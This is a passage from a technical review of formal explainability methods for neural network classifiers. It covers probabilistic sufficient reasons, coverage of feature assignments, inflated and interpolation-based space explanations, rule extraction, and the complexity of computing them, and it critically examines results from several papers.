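$$\sum_{x_S}\Pr(x_S)\cdot 2P_1P_0\,(g_1-g_0)^2,$$

where $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the probabilities of $x_t=1$ and $x_t=0$ within the group, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the shares of class 1 in the two halves. A sum of squares with nonnegative weights cannot be negative. When feature 2 joins {1}, only the group with $x_1=1$ contributes. Its halves have shares 1 and 1/2, and the increase is 1/16, from 0.8125 to 0.875. The paper extends the proof to real-valued features, any number of classes and any distribution.

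At a single input, however, holding a feature fixed can lower the probability. At input 1000, redrawing all the features preserves class 0 with probability 0.625. Holding $x_1=1$ lowers this to 0.25, because most inputs with $x_1=1$ are in class 1. If feature 4 is left out, eight inputs remain. Holding feature 1 raises the probability by 0.375 at seven of them and lowers it by 0.375 at the other, so the average still rises.

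If the features are independent, the value is also supermodular, meaning a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. In the example, feature 3 adds 0.031 to the empty set, 0.0625 to {1} or {2}, and 0.125 to {1,2}. Its contribution grows because $x_3$ matters only when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and the larger sets identify those inputs.

Koriche and Bounia prove a formula from which both properties follow. For uniform binary features, code the classes as −1 and +1, and code the parity of any set $T$ of features in the same way. The energy $E(T)$ is the square of the average product of the class and the parity of $T$. The energies of all the sets add up to 1, and

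$$v(S)=\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\sum_{T\subseteq S}E(T)\Bigr).$$

In the example, {1} has energy 9/16, and each of the other seven subsets of {1,2,3}, including the empty one, has energy 1/16. The four subsets of {1,2} total 12/16, which gives $v=0.875$ as before. Adding feature $i$ to $S$ adds the energy of every set made up of $i$ and any members of $S$. That amount is never negative and never shrinks as $S$ grows.

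Without independence, supermodularity can fail. Bassan, Huang and Katz give an example in which the class is $x_1$ and $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$. With their probabilities, feature 2 adds 0.08 to the value of the empty set but nothing to the value of {1}, because it is useful only as a substitute for feature 1.

### Finding small sets

Because of monotonicity, one pass of the deletion method finds a minimal set for any $\delta$, as in the exact case. In the example with $\delta=0.85$, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives {1,3} and the reverse order gives {1,2}. The paper's version drops the least harmful feature at each step. Its pseudocode stops as soon as any one feature is indispensable, which at $\delta=0.8$ would keep all four features. The proof in the appendix uses the correct rule, which is to stop only when every remaining feature is indispensable.

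For a single input, deletion can stop at a set of features even though a smaller subset would work. Suppose two features each take the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and an input is in class 1 if both features equal 2 or neither does. At the input (2,2), holding both features preserves the class with certainty, holding one preserves it with probability 1/3, and holding none preserves it with probability 5/9. At $\delta=0.5$ the method can't drop either feature, although the empty set meets the threshold.

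Each step of the deletion method requires computing $v(S)$, which is a hard counting problem for a neural network and a general distribution. Bassan, Huang and Katz avoid this problem by replacing the distribution with a dataset $D$, in which each row has probability $1/|D|$. The program runs the network once on each row, then compares pairs of rows that agree on $S$. The whole search takes polynomial time for any model that can compute its predictions in polynomial time, and it doesn't need a verifier.

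This finds a minimal set but not necessarily a smallest one. For that, the paper proposes a greedy method that starts with the empty set and keeps adding the feature that raises the value most. For contrastive reasons, a feature adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one, and a classical theorem then bounds the size of the result at a factor of order $\ln|D|$ above the smallest. The bound for sufficient reasons has an extra term $1/(1-\kappa)$, where the curvature is

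$$\kappa=1-\min_i\frac{v([n])-v([n]\setminus\{i\})}{v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)}$$

and $[n]$ is the set of all features. The paper calls both factors constant because it treats the size of the dataset as fixed.

These bounds also assume that the features are independent within the dataset. This is restrictive because the dataset must then contain every combination of the values that its features take. If $m$ features vary, there must be at least $2^m$ rows, so a dataset with a million rows can have at most 19 varying features. A program could then try all $2^m\le|D|$ sets and find a smallest one exactly in polynomial time, so approximation is unnecessary whenever the theorems apply.

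The proof for sufficient reasons has another gap. It removes redundant features to keep the denominator in $\kappa$ above zero, which assumes that only a redundant feature adds nothing to the empty set. Parity of two features is a counterexample, since either feature alone leaves the value at 0.5 while both together raise it to 1. The curvature as printed is also never positive when $v$ is supermodular, so the extra term never exceeds 1 and doesn't measure any added difficulty. The result on deletion has neither problem, because monotonicity doesn't require independence.

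### Is the average really easier?

Bassan, Huang and Katz contrast this with a hardness result for single inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal $\delta$-sufficient reason for one prediction of a neural network, even if the dataset has only one row. Their proof starts from a logical formula that is false when all its variables are 1. They build a network that returns 1 if the formula is true or if all the features are 1. The input to be explained is all ones, and the dataset's only row is all zeros. Fixing the features in a set $S$ and taking the other values from that row gives an input with ones on $S$ and zeros elsewhere. If $S$ omits any feature, the class stays 1 exactly when this input satisfies the formula. The full set is therefore the only sufficient reason exactly when the formula has no solution, which is NP-hard to decide.

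They also conclude that no algorithm can approximate the smallest size for a single input within a bounded factor. For sufficient reasons, "bounded" cannot include factors that grow with the number of features $n$, because the full feature set is always a sufficient reason and is at most $n$ times as large as any nonempty one.

The contrast is less clear than the theorems suggest, because the two results use the dataset differently. The algorithm for the average only compares existing rows, while the hardness proof combines values from two inputs into a new one. If single inputs also had to be compared only with existing rows, finding a minimal set for a row at $\delta=1$ would be easy, because the deletion method would only need to search the table. If the average allowed combined inputs, it would no longer be monotonic. For example, if a dataset has the rows 00 and 11 and the network computes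 parity, both rows are in class 0. Swapping all the features preserves the class, so the empty set has the value 1. Holding feature 1 fixed and swapping feature 2 between the rows produces 01 and 10, which are in class 1, so the value falls to 0.5.

Decision trees allow a fairer comparison because the distribution is the same for both problems. When features are independent, a program can compute $v(S)$ for a tree by going through all pairs of leaves, and it can find a minimal global set in polynomial time. Finding a minimal set for a single input is NP-hard, even under the uniform distribution. Averaging over inputs therefore makes the problem easier for trees.

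### From the dataset to unseen inputs

A value computed from a dataset describes the rows in that dataset, and it can be a perfect 1 for a trivial reason. If each loan application has its own reference number, each row matches only itself on that feature, so {reference number} has the value 1 for any network, even one that ignores the number. Incomes recorded to the cent cause the same problem. Grouping incomes into bands helps, but the value then depends on the choice of bands.

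Koriche and Bounia make the related objection that, with many features, a dataset covers a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, so the chosen set may miss interactions that appear only outside the dataset.

If one set $S$ is chosen in advance and someone can draw new inputs and redraw their free features, 5,000 such pairs are enough to estimate $v(S)$ to within 0.02 with a probability of at least 96%, by a standard inequality for averages. This only covers inputs from the distribution that produced the samples, so the estimate may be wrong if next year's applicants differ from this year's. Sampling also can't establish the exact guarantee, because a counterexample may be too rare to turn up.

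### Searching by energy

Koriche and Bounia instead fix a number $k$ and look for the highest-value set of at most $k$ features. They assume that the features are independent and take finitely many values, that every combination of values is possible, and that the program can run the network on any input.

Their program first looks for sets of features with high energy. It splits all sets by whether they contain feature 1, then feature 2, and so on, and estimates each branch's total energy from pairs of inputs that agree on the features not yet used for splitting. Since the energies add up to 1, only a few branches can have high energy, and the program abandons the rest. It then discards features with little energy and tries every set of at most $k$ remaining features. With a probability the user chooses, the result is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. The running time is polynomial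 in the number of features but exponential in $k$.

The search is designed for cases like parity, where no single feature helps. In one test with 16 features, a function replaces the network. It returns 1 if a "distractor" feature is 1, and otherwise returns the parity of several other features. The distractor alone raises the value from 0.625 to 0.75. Adding only some of the parity features changes nothing, but adding all of them raises the value to 1. The energy search found the full set in all 40 runs. A greedy method that adds one feature at a time stopped at the distractor in 28 of the 30 runs with $k\ge3$.

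On real data the difference was much smaller. Koriche and Bounia trained networks with 100 hidden ReLU units on nine public datasets, after reducing each feature to a yes-or-no test. They ran both methods six times for each $k$ from 1 to 5. The energy search found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, and the greedy method found it in 211. The greedy method's worst result was 0.018 below the best value. The greedy method took a fraction of a second, while the energy search took between 4 and 41 minutes at $k=5$ on the five datasets below.

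| Dataset | Features | Best value with five features | Energy search found the best set | Greedy method found the best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 8 | 0.920 | 30 of 30 runs | 25 of 30 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 0.751 | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 13 | 0.890 | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Mushroom | 20 | 0.817 | 24 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| German credit | 20 | 0.783 | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

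The theoretical guarantee contributes little to these results. The experiments use $\varepsilon=0.35$, but with two classes every set has a value of at least 0.5. For tic-tac-toe, the guarantee would allow any value above 0.401, and every set of squares has such a value. The evidence that the method works comes from comparing its answers with the true optimum, which is possible only when there are few features. With about 60 features, a run took several hours and the pruning removed every feature because none had enough energy.

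Assuming that features are independent also affects what the explanations mean. For COMPAS, the best set of three consists of "older than 31", "more than two prior offenses" and "under 25". If features are independent, some inputs are both over 31 and under 25, so the value of 0.862 for this set is partly an average over defendants who can't exist. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that their assumption misses dependencies in real data and leave more realistic distributions to future work.

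### Learning the region as well

So far the region has been given in advance. Chen and colleagues learn it together with the features. Their score for an input region $A$ and an output region $B$ is

$$\Pr(f(x)\in B\mid x\in A)\cdot\Pr(f(x)\notin B\mid x\notin A).$$

The first factor measures whether being in $A$ is sufficient for an output in $B$, and the second measures whether it is necessary. Suppose $B$ is class 1 of the example network. The region $x_1=1$ scores $3/4\cdot1=0.75$. The region $x_1=x_2=1$ scores $1\cdot5/6$, because one in six inputs outside it is also in class 1.

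The set of all inputs with outputs in $B$ always scores 1, but for a neural network it may be too complicated to describe. Chen and colleagues therefore require the boundary of $A$ to be a quadratic surface, such as an ellipsoid. For a classifier with one output, $B$ is an interval, such as all outputs above 0.8. A mask gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to the boundary. To calculate the score during training, the program replaces the values of low-weight features with values from other rows of the data, much as the free features vary in a sufficient reason. It adjusts the boundary, the interval and the mask together by gradient descent, and at the end keeps the features with weights above 0.5.

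They tested the method on four datasets against 17 others, and it had the highest combined score on each.

| Dataset | Score on test data | Best score among the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.988 | 0.966 |
| Loan delinquency | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Phishing websites | 0.950 | 0.893 |
| German credit | 0.750 | 0.720 |

The comparison somewhat favors the new method because it optimizes the score that the table reports. Six of the competitors produce features or feature scores instead of regions, so Chen and colleagues converted their output into boxes before scoring it. The scores are estimates from test data and don't rule out exceptions. On German credit, the sufficiency score is 0.882, so about 12% of the test inputs inside the learned region have outputs outside the target interval.

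A quadratic boundary is also harder to read than a list of features. With ten selected features, it has up to 66 coefficients, and an applicant could not easily tell from them which change would move her application into the region. Selecting only two or three features would make the boundary simple enough to draw but might lower the score.

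## Which inputs a given feature assignment explains

Suppose a lender writes to a rejected applicant: "You have no income and an unpaid loan, and the network declines any application with those two answers." The same letter may be correct for other applicants. The two features and their values form a feature assignment, and the applicants for whom the letter is correct form its coverage.

### All matching inputs or none

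Suppose the features outside a set $S$ can take any values, and that assigning the values $a$ to the features in $S$ explains an input $x$. Then every input that matches the assignment is in the class $f(x)$. If $y$ is another matching input, then $f(y) = f(x)$, and the inputs that agree with $y$ on $S$ are exactly those that match the assignment, so they are all in the class $f(y)$. The assignment therefore explains $y$ as well. It follows that an assignment explains either every input that matches it or none.

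An assignment that guarantees a class and fixes $k$ of $n$ Boolean features covers $2^{n-k}$ inputs, one for each way to set the remaining features. The example network predicts class 1 when $x_1=1$ and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1. For this network, the assignment $x_1=x_2=1$ covers four of the sixteen inputs, and $x_1=0$ covers eight.

When every feature is binary, each additional fixed feature halves the coverage, so the smallest sufficient reason of an input also has the largest coverage. If some features have more than two values, a smaller reason can cover fewer inputs. Fixing one feature with ten values leaves a tenth of all inputs, while fixing two binary features leaves a quarter. These counts also include combinations that no applicant has. An assignment may cover 100,000 possible inputs but match only one row of last year's applications, so a lender would want both numbers.

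Whether an explanation is minimal depends only on the assigned values. If the assignment guarantees class $c$, dropping feature $i$ breaks the guarantee exactly when

$$\exists z:\quad z_{S\setminus\{i\}}=a_{S\setminus\{i\}}\;\text{ and }\; f(z)\neq c.$$

This condition depends on $a$ and $c$, but not on the explained input's values outside $S$. An assignment that is minimal for one matching input is therefore minimal for all of them.

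Whether a feature assignment is the smallest explanation depends on the rest of the input, because competing explanations may use features that the assignment leaves free. If we ignore feature 4, the assignment $x_2=x_3=0$ covers 000 and 100. It is minimal for both, since without $x_2=0$ the input could be 110, and without $x_3=0$ it could be 101. At 100 it is the only explanation and so the smallest. At 000 it is not the smallest, because the single condition $x_1=0$ is enough.

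### The same features without their values

A feature set without values explains an input if the input's own values for those features guarantee its class. The inputs that a set explains are therefore the combined coverage of all the lists of values for its features that guarantee some class. For {1}, only $x_1=0$ guarantees a class, so {1} explains exactly the inputs with $x_1=0$. For {1,2}, three of the four lists (00, 01 and 11) do. The twelve inputs that {1,2} explains don't form a box, because a box containing 0000 and 1100 would also contain 1000, which {1,2} doesn't explain.

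The table counts the inputs, out of sixteen, for which each set is sufficient, minimal and smallest.

| Feature set | Sufficient | Minimal | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| {1,2} | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| {1,3} | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| {1,2,3} | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Adding features to a set can only raise the number in the second column. The global sufficient reason, {1,2,3}, isn't a minimal explanation of any single input.

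### When free features can move only a little

Coverage behaves differently if the free features must stay within a ball around the input. Suppose the features in the example can take any value from 0 to 1, so that class 1 means $2x_1+x_2+x_3>2$, and each free feature can move by at most 0.1. For inputs matching the assignment $x_1=0.5$, class 1 means $x_2+x_3>1$.

This assignment explains nothing unless we apply the limit, which keeps the sum $x_2+x_3$ from changing by more than 0.2. The assignment then explains the matching inputs whose sum is above 1.2 and those whose sum is at most 0.8. If we draw $x_2$ and $x_3$ as the sides of a square, the coverage is no longer a box but two triangles in opposite corners, one in class 1 and the other in class 0. The assignment explains no inputs in the band between them.

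This happens because each input has its own ball. The assignment explains (0.5, 0.7, 0.7), and the ball around that input contains (0.5, 0.6, 0.6), which is in the same class. But the assignment doesn't explain (0.5, 0.6, 0.6), because the ball around it contains (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is in class 0. An applicant can therefore be covered by the guarantee given to someone else even though the same explanation doesn't apply to them.

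### Coverage when features constrain each other

If some combinations of values are impossible, an input can have many explanations that differ only on paper. Cooper and Amgoud give an example that, with 21 binary features, works as follows. The classifier simply returns feature 21, and a constraint makes feature 21 equal to 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty features are 1. For the input with 21 ones, $x_{21}=1$ is an explanation. But any ten of the other features also guarantee the class among possible inputs, which adds 184,756 explanations. (The formula in the paper gives a larger number, because it also counts feature 21 among the features to choose from.)

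Each set of ten features covers only some of the possible inputs with $x_{21}=1$. The same relation holds in a smaller example, where a classifier returns 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. Its output for a pregnant woman has two explanations, "is a woman" and "is pregnant". The first covers everyone the second does, as well as women who are not pregnant, so Cooper and Amgoud regard the second as redundant.

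Three new types of explanation are computed over possible inputs only. A coverage-based explanation guarantees the class, and no other guarantee that applies to the input covers all the same inputs and more. It may still contain unnecessary conditions. Suppose $x_3=1$ holds exactly when $x_1=x_2=1$. Then $x_3=1$ has the same coverage as all three conditions together, so if one is a coverage-based explanation, both are. A minimal coverage-based explanation contains no smaller coverage-based explanation. In this example, both $x_3=1$ and $x_1=x_2=1$ can be minimal. Keeping one explanation from each group with equal coverage gives preferred coverage-based explanations.

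| Type, over possible inputs | Has no removable condition | No explanation is a special case of another | No two have equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimal explanation | yes | no | no |
| Coverage-based | no | yes | no |
| Minimal coverage-based | yes | yes | no |
| Preferred coverage-based | yes | yes | yes |

Cooper and Amgoud prove that all four types also have a property they call coherence, meaning that no possible input matches explanations of two different classes. In their example of a violation, "it milks its young" explains why a mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" explains why an eagle is not, so a platypus matches both explanations.

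Cooper and Amgoud propose computing coverage and guarantees only from a sample to reduce computation for large networks, but coherence then fails. One of their classifiers returns 1 when $x_1=x_2=1$ or $x_3=x_4=1$. Their sample of six inputs contains none with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, so $x_1=1$ counts as an explanation of class 1 even though the input 1000 is in class 0.

Coverage also can't show which features a classifier uses. Suppose a second classifier ignores feature 21 and returns 1 if at least ten of the first twenty features are 1. It always agrees with the first classifier on possible inputs, so it has the same coverage-based explanation, $x_{21}=1$, even though it never uses that feature. Coverage favors the broadest correct statement about the possible inputs. An auditor who wants to know which features the network uses has to test impossible inputs as well.

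### Widening values into ranges

Exact values make for poor coverage when features are numerical. Hardly anyone else matches "height 1.825 m", whereas "height between 1.75 m and 1.84 m" applies to many people. Inflated explanations, introduced earlier as boxes, replace each value $x_j$ in an explanation $S$ with a set $E_j$ that contains it, such that

$$\forall z:\quad \bigl(z_j\in E_j \text{ for all } j\in S\bigr)\rightarrow f(z)=f(x),$$

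and no $E_j$ can grow without breaking the guarantee.

The algorithm in *Delivering Inflated Explanations* starts from an ordinary explanation and widens the set of allowed values for one feature at a time. If the feature is a category, such as a color, the algorithm tries each of the other values and keeps those that preserve the guarantee. If the feature is a number, the algorithm moves the two ends of the range outward in small steps. It never widens a binary feature, because a feature that could take both values would not be in a minimal explanation.

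One example in the paper is a list of rules that rates accident risk by age group and car color. Adults are low-risk. Young and senior drivers are high-risk if their car is red, blue, green or black, and low-risk if it is silver or white. For a young driver with a red car, the explanation contains both features and covers one of the 18 combinations. The algorithm can add "senior" and the other three high-risk colors, but not "adult". The expanded explanation covers all eight high-risk combinations. The paper's own answer leaves out black, although its rules classify black cars the same way as red ones.

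In a second example, a student's score is the larger of her mark for an optional project and a weighted mark made up of 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student has 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project. The explanation of her B consists of the quiz and project marks. Even with full marks on the exam and homework, her weighted mark stays below 9 as long as her quiz mark is below 6.67, and a project mark of 7 or more rules out a lower grade. The inflated explanation allows a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8. The upper limits are slightly below the exact ones because the algorithm moves in steps.

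The order of the features affects the result. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey of such methods, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues note that features early in the order usually get wider ranges and that the final box is typically not the largest one. In the real-valued example network, one explanation at the input (1, 1, 1) is $x_1=x_2=1$. If the algorithm widens $x_1$ first, it can allow every value above 0.5, but then $x_2$ can't drop below 1 because $2x_1+x_2$ could already be barely above 2. Widening $x_2$ first allows every value above 0 but leaves $x_1$ fixed at 1. Both boxes have zero volume. The box $x_1>0.75$, $x_2>0.5$ also guarantees class 1 and covers an eighth of the input space, but the algorithm can't find it because it widens each feature as far as possible before trying the next.

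No box is ideal here because a box limits each feature separately, so it cannot allow a low value of one feature only when the other is high enough. The condition $2x_1+x_2>2$ can. It guarantees class 1 and covers a quarter of the space, twice as much as the best box that leaves $x_3$ free.

### Space explanations and Craig interpolation

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) allows conditions of this kind. It defines a space explanation of a class as any formula $\varphi$ about the input features such that every input satisfying $\varphi$ is in that class. Assignments and boxes are special cases. Unlike the learned regions of Chen and colleagues, a space explanation has no exceptions.

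Labbaf and colleagues find such formulas using Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. If two formulas $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, a Craig interpolant is a third formula $I$ with three properties: $A$ implies $I$; $I$ and $B$ can't both be true; and $I$ contains only variables that occur in both $A$ and $B$.

To explain the class $f(x)$ of an input $x$, $A$ fixes every feature at its value in $x$. $B$ describes the network and the allowed range of each feature, and requires a class other than $f(x)$. $A$ and $B$ contradict each other because the network gives $x$ the class $f(x)$. An interpolant is therefore true at $x$, and every input that satisfies it is in class $f(x)$. The interpolant mentions only input features because $A$ does not mention the network's internal units. It is therefore a space explanation that covers $x$.

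The interpolant comes from the solver's proof of the contradiction. Take the input (1, 0.8, 0.6) in the real-valued example.

1. $A$ includes the inequalities $x_1\ge1$, $x_2\ge0.8$ and $x_3\ge0.6$.
2. $B$ requires class 0, so $2x_1+x_2+x_3\le2$.
3. Twice the first inequality in $A$ plus the other two gives $2x_1+x_2+x_3\ge3.4$, which contradicts $B$. By a classical result, Farkas' lemma, any contradictory set of linear inequalities has a weighted sum that makes the contradiction obvious.
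4. The part of the sum that comes from $A$ is an interpolant: $2x_1+x_2+x_3\ge3.4$.

One could also negate the part that comes from $B$, which gives $2x_1+x_2+x_3>2$. Any threshold in between works too. Labbaf and colleagues call these versions strong, weak and mid, because a logically stronger formula covers fewer inputs.

| Version | Interpolant | Share of the input space |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | $2x_1+x_2+x_3\ge3.4$ | 1.8% |
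| Mid | $2x_1+x_2+x_3\ge2.7$ | 18% |
| Weak | $2x_1+x_2+x_3>2$ | 50%, all of class 1 |

A different proof gives a different interpolant. $B$ already contains $x_3\ge0$, so the solver could leave out $x_3\ge0.6$ and add only the other two inequalities from $A$. The strong interpolant would then be $2x_1+x_2\ge2.8$, and the weak one would be the earlier condition $2x_1+x_2>2$. The user chooses between the strong and weak interpolants but has little control over which proof the solver finds.

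When the network has more than one ReLU unit, the solver splits the problem into cases according to which units output zero. It derives a contradiction in each case and joins the partial interpolants with "and" and "or". The resulting region can have many flat sides and need not be convex.

The survey by Kolárik and colleagues compares the shapes on a network with two hidden units. Its three features range from 0 to 4, and it predicts the first of two classes when

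$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_3)\ge4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1-x_3).$$

For the input (1, 1, 3), the ordinary explanation is $x_1=1$, $x_3=3$, which covers a line. The ranges $x_1\ge1$ and $x_3\ge3$ cover a box that fills 19% of the space. The space explanation $x_1+x_3\ge4$ covers a prism that fills 50%. This explanation is valid because $x_2$ never exceeds 4, so the right-hand side is always zero. The whole class fills 91% of the space, so the prism leaves out much of it.

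### How general the computed explanations are

Labbaf and colleagues tested interpolation on three networks. The first predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical measurements and has one hidden layer of 50 units. The second sorts people into seven levels of obesity from 15 features and has hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 units. The third recognizes handwritten digits from the 784 pixels of each image in the MNIST dataset and has one hidden layer of 200 units. Computing one explanation took about 0.04 seconds for the first network, 0.3 seconds for the second and 10 seconds for the third.

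For the heart attack network, they also computed ordinary explanations and widened them into intervals using inflation. Their version of inflation limits the number of attempts. The table gives averages, and the interpolants are the weak version.

| Explanation | Features with more than one allowed value | Inequalities | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
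| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The second column is a crude measure of generality. A feature counts in full even if it can move only slightly, so 100% doesn't mean that the interpolants cover more inputs. Labbaf and colleagues consistently found that the interpolant and the interval explanation overlapped without either containing the other. These results don't support the paper's general claim that interpolants are more general than existing explanations. However, starting from the interval explanation instead of the single input guarantees a region at least as large. In their tests, the region was always strictly larger, and computing it took 2.53 seconds on average.

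Interpolation makes explanations harder to read. A patient or doctor could not use an explanation made of 51 inequalities over 13 features. Labbaf and colleagues shorten the formulas by removing inequalities that the proof doesn't need. Removing as many as possible cut the strong interpolants for the heart attack network from 51 inequalities to 3.8, but took 17 seconds. For the other two networks, the full reduction ran out of time.

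Another option is to interpolate over two features while holding the rest at the input's values, which gives a region that one can draw on paper. In one such drawing, the network predicts high risk for older patients with lower blood pressure. High blood pressure is the well-known risk factor, yet Labbaf and colleagues present this relation as resembling the real world. The drawing correctly describes the network for patients who share the input patient's other measurements, and it may have revealed a flaw in the network.

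### Using the activation of each unit

Interpolation slows down as networks get deeper, because every ReLU unit can double the number of cases. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of cases by first running the network on the input. This shows which units are active (the sum inside the ReLU is positive) and which are inactive (the output is zero).

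The first technique, guiding, makes the solver try each unit's observed state first. The solver can still try the other state, so the explanation remains valid. Guiding mainly speeds up the search, but it can also lead to a different proof and therefore a different explanation. The second technique, fixing, removes the other state from the encoding. A network with all its units fixed is linear, which makes the proof much simpler. But the proof then applies to the fixed network, so the explanation must also include the condition that every fixed unit stays in its observed state. On inputs that meet this condition, the fixed and original networks compute the same output, so the combined explanation is valid for the original.

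The extra conditions don't necessarily shrink the explanation. In the survey's network with two hidden units, the first unit is active and the second is inactive at (1, 1, 3). With both states fixed, the network predicts the first class for every input, so the only remaining conditions are that the units keep their states: $2x_1+x_3>0$ and $x_2\le x_1+x_3$. These conditions cover 83% of the space, compared with 50% for $x_1+x_3\ge4$, and contain nearly all of the class.

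Fixing every unit can be too restrictive, so Kolárik and colleagues also test a hybrid. They search near the input for a second input with a different prediction, then leave free the units whose state differs between the two and fix the rest. The free units are likely to matter for the boundary between the classes. The hybrid also guides the solver on all units.

The experiments tested the methods on 100 inputs from each of five datasets: heart attack risk, obesity, MNIST, GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR10 (everyday objects). The GTSRB and CIFAR10 inputs are color images with 3,072 input values each. The networks had 50 units per hidden layer, with up to 8 layers for the medical data and up to 14 for the images. The time limit per explanation was 5 minutes for the medical data, 10 for MNIST and CIFAR10, and 15 for GTSRB.

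The 2025 method never finished on heart attack networks with more than four layers. Guiding alone improved on it substantially. Fixing every unit was fastest on the medical data and GTSRB, but timed out on some of the deeper MNIST and CIFAR10 networks. The hybrid was usually the best or second best. Kolárik and colleagues also ran VeriX, which computes ordinary explanations with one verifier query per feature. It was much slower on images, which have many features, and slightly faster on the heart attack networks.

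To measure generality, they checked which explanations contained which on heart attack networks with one to four layers, using the strong version of interpolation.

| Comparison | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Guided explanation equivalent to the 2025 method's | 98% |
| Guided explanation contained in the one with all units fixed | 100% |
| Guided explanation contained in the hybrid one | 95% |
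| Hybrid explanation contained in the one with all units fixed | 98% |

Fixing the units' states made the explanations faster to compute and at least as general. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the region in which all units keep their state is still large, and that interpolation generalizes better when there are fewer cases to combine. However, the evidence comes from small networks and the strong version. With weaker versions, the regions often overlapped without either containing the other. The formulas can also take up megabytes, so people need a drawing or another summary to understand them.

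### Covering a whole class

A single assignment rarely covers a whole class, but if the features are discrete, several together always can, because every input has at least one explanation. In the example network, $x_1=x_2=1$ and $x_1=x_3=1$ together cover class 1. Both are needed because only the first covers 1100 and only the second covers 1010. Class 0 also needs two assignments, $x_1=0$ and $x_2=x_3=0$. These four rules reproduce the network exactly.

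Even a simple network can require a very large number of rules. The earlier classifier returns 1 when at least ten of its 20 features are 1. An input with exactly ten ones has only one explanation, those ten features. Covering class 1 therefore takes a separate rule for each such input, or 184,756 in all. A single space explanation, $x_1+\dots+x_{20}\ge10$, covers the same class.

If a short list of rules matters more than a guarantee, one can learn the rules from single explanations. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) does this for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The networks it studies mix each paper's words with those of papers up to two links away, then apply a linear classifier.

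They first explain each paper's predicted topic with a minimal set of word occurrences, such as "the word *neural* in this cited paper", that preserves the prediction no matter which other words are deleted. Because the network is linear, a program can find the worst deletion directly. It removes every word outside the set that favors the predicted topic over a rival, keeps every word that favors the rival, and checks whether the prediction still holds. The perturbation domain includes only deletions, so adding a new word could still change the predicted topic.

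These explanations refer to particular papers and don't transfer between papers. Cavalcante and Rocha therefore keep only each word and its distance in links, as in "the explanation contains *neural* one link away". They then train a decision tree to predict the network's output from these facts, and read each path through the tree as a rule. The table compares the rules with those of LogicXGNN, an earlier method that also learns rules with a decision tree. Agreement is the share of test papers that the rules and the network assign to the same topic.

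| Dataset | Agreement | Rules | LogicXGNN agreement | LogicXGNN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

Ten of the rules cover 80% of the papers in Cora and 99% of those in PubMed, where "cover" means only that a paper matches at least one rule. Cavalcante and Rocha state that the rules carry no guarantee, and on Citeseer the rules give the wrong topic for about one test paper in six.

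The agreement figures also overstate how well the rules predict the network's output. Applying a rule to a new paper requires the explanation of that paper, and computing the explanation requires already knowing the predicted topic. A word can stay in a minimal explanation only if it favors the predicted topic over at least one other, so the words in the explanation partly reveal the prediction. A fairer test would use rules about the words in the papers themselves, which someone could apply without running the network first.

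## How hard these questions are to compute

A reader can answer any question about the example network by checking all sixteen of its inputs, but realistic classifiers have far too many inputs for this. Some questions have a faster method. For others, most researchers believe that no method is fast on every classifier. Whether a question has a fast method can depend on whether it concerns one input or a region.

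### Three kinds of classifier

Bassan and colleagues compare ReLU networks with two simpler kinds of classifier, perceptrons and decision diagrams. A perceptron has no hidden layer and compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The example network is a perceptron, since it only compares $2x_1+x_2+x_3$ with 2. A decision diagram tests one feature at a time, follows the branch for its value, and never tests the same feature twice on the way to a class. A decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never rejoin.

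In the table, P means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Every other entry names a complexity class for which the question is complete, meaning that the question belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it.

| Question | Diagram, one input | Diagram, all inputs | Perceptron, one input | Perceptron, all inputs | ReLU network, one input | ReLU network, all inputs |
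|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is $S$ sufficient? | P | P | P | coNP | coNP | coNP |
| Is some set of at most $k$ features sufficient? | NP | P | P | coNP | $\Sigma_2^P$ | coNP |
| Is feature $i$ necessary? | P | P | P | P | P | coNP |
| Is feature $i$ redundant? | coNP | P | coNP | coNP | $\Pi_2^P$ | coNP |
| How many completions keep the class? | P | P | #P | #P | #P | #P |

In the entries for all inputs, "sufficient" means a global sufficient reason, and "necessary" means always present in the whole space. Many of the entries for one input come from earlier work, including a 2020 paper by Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux.

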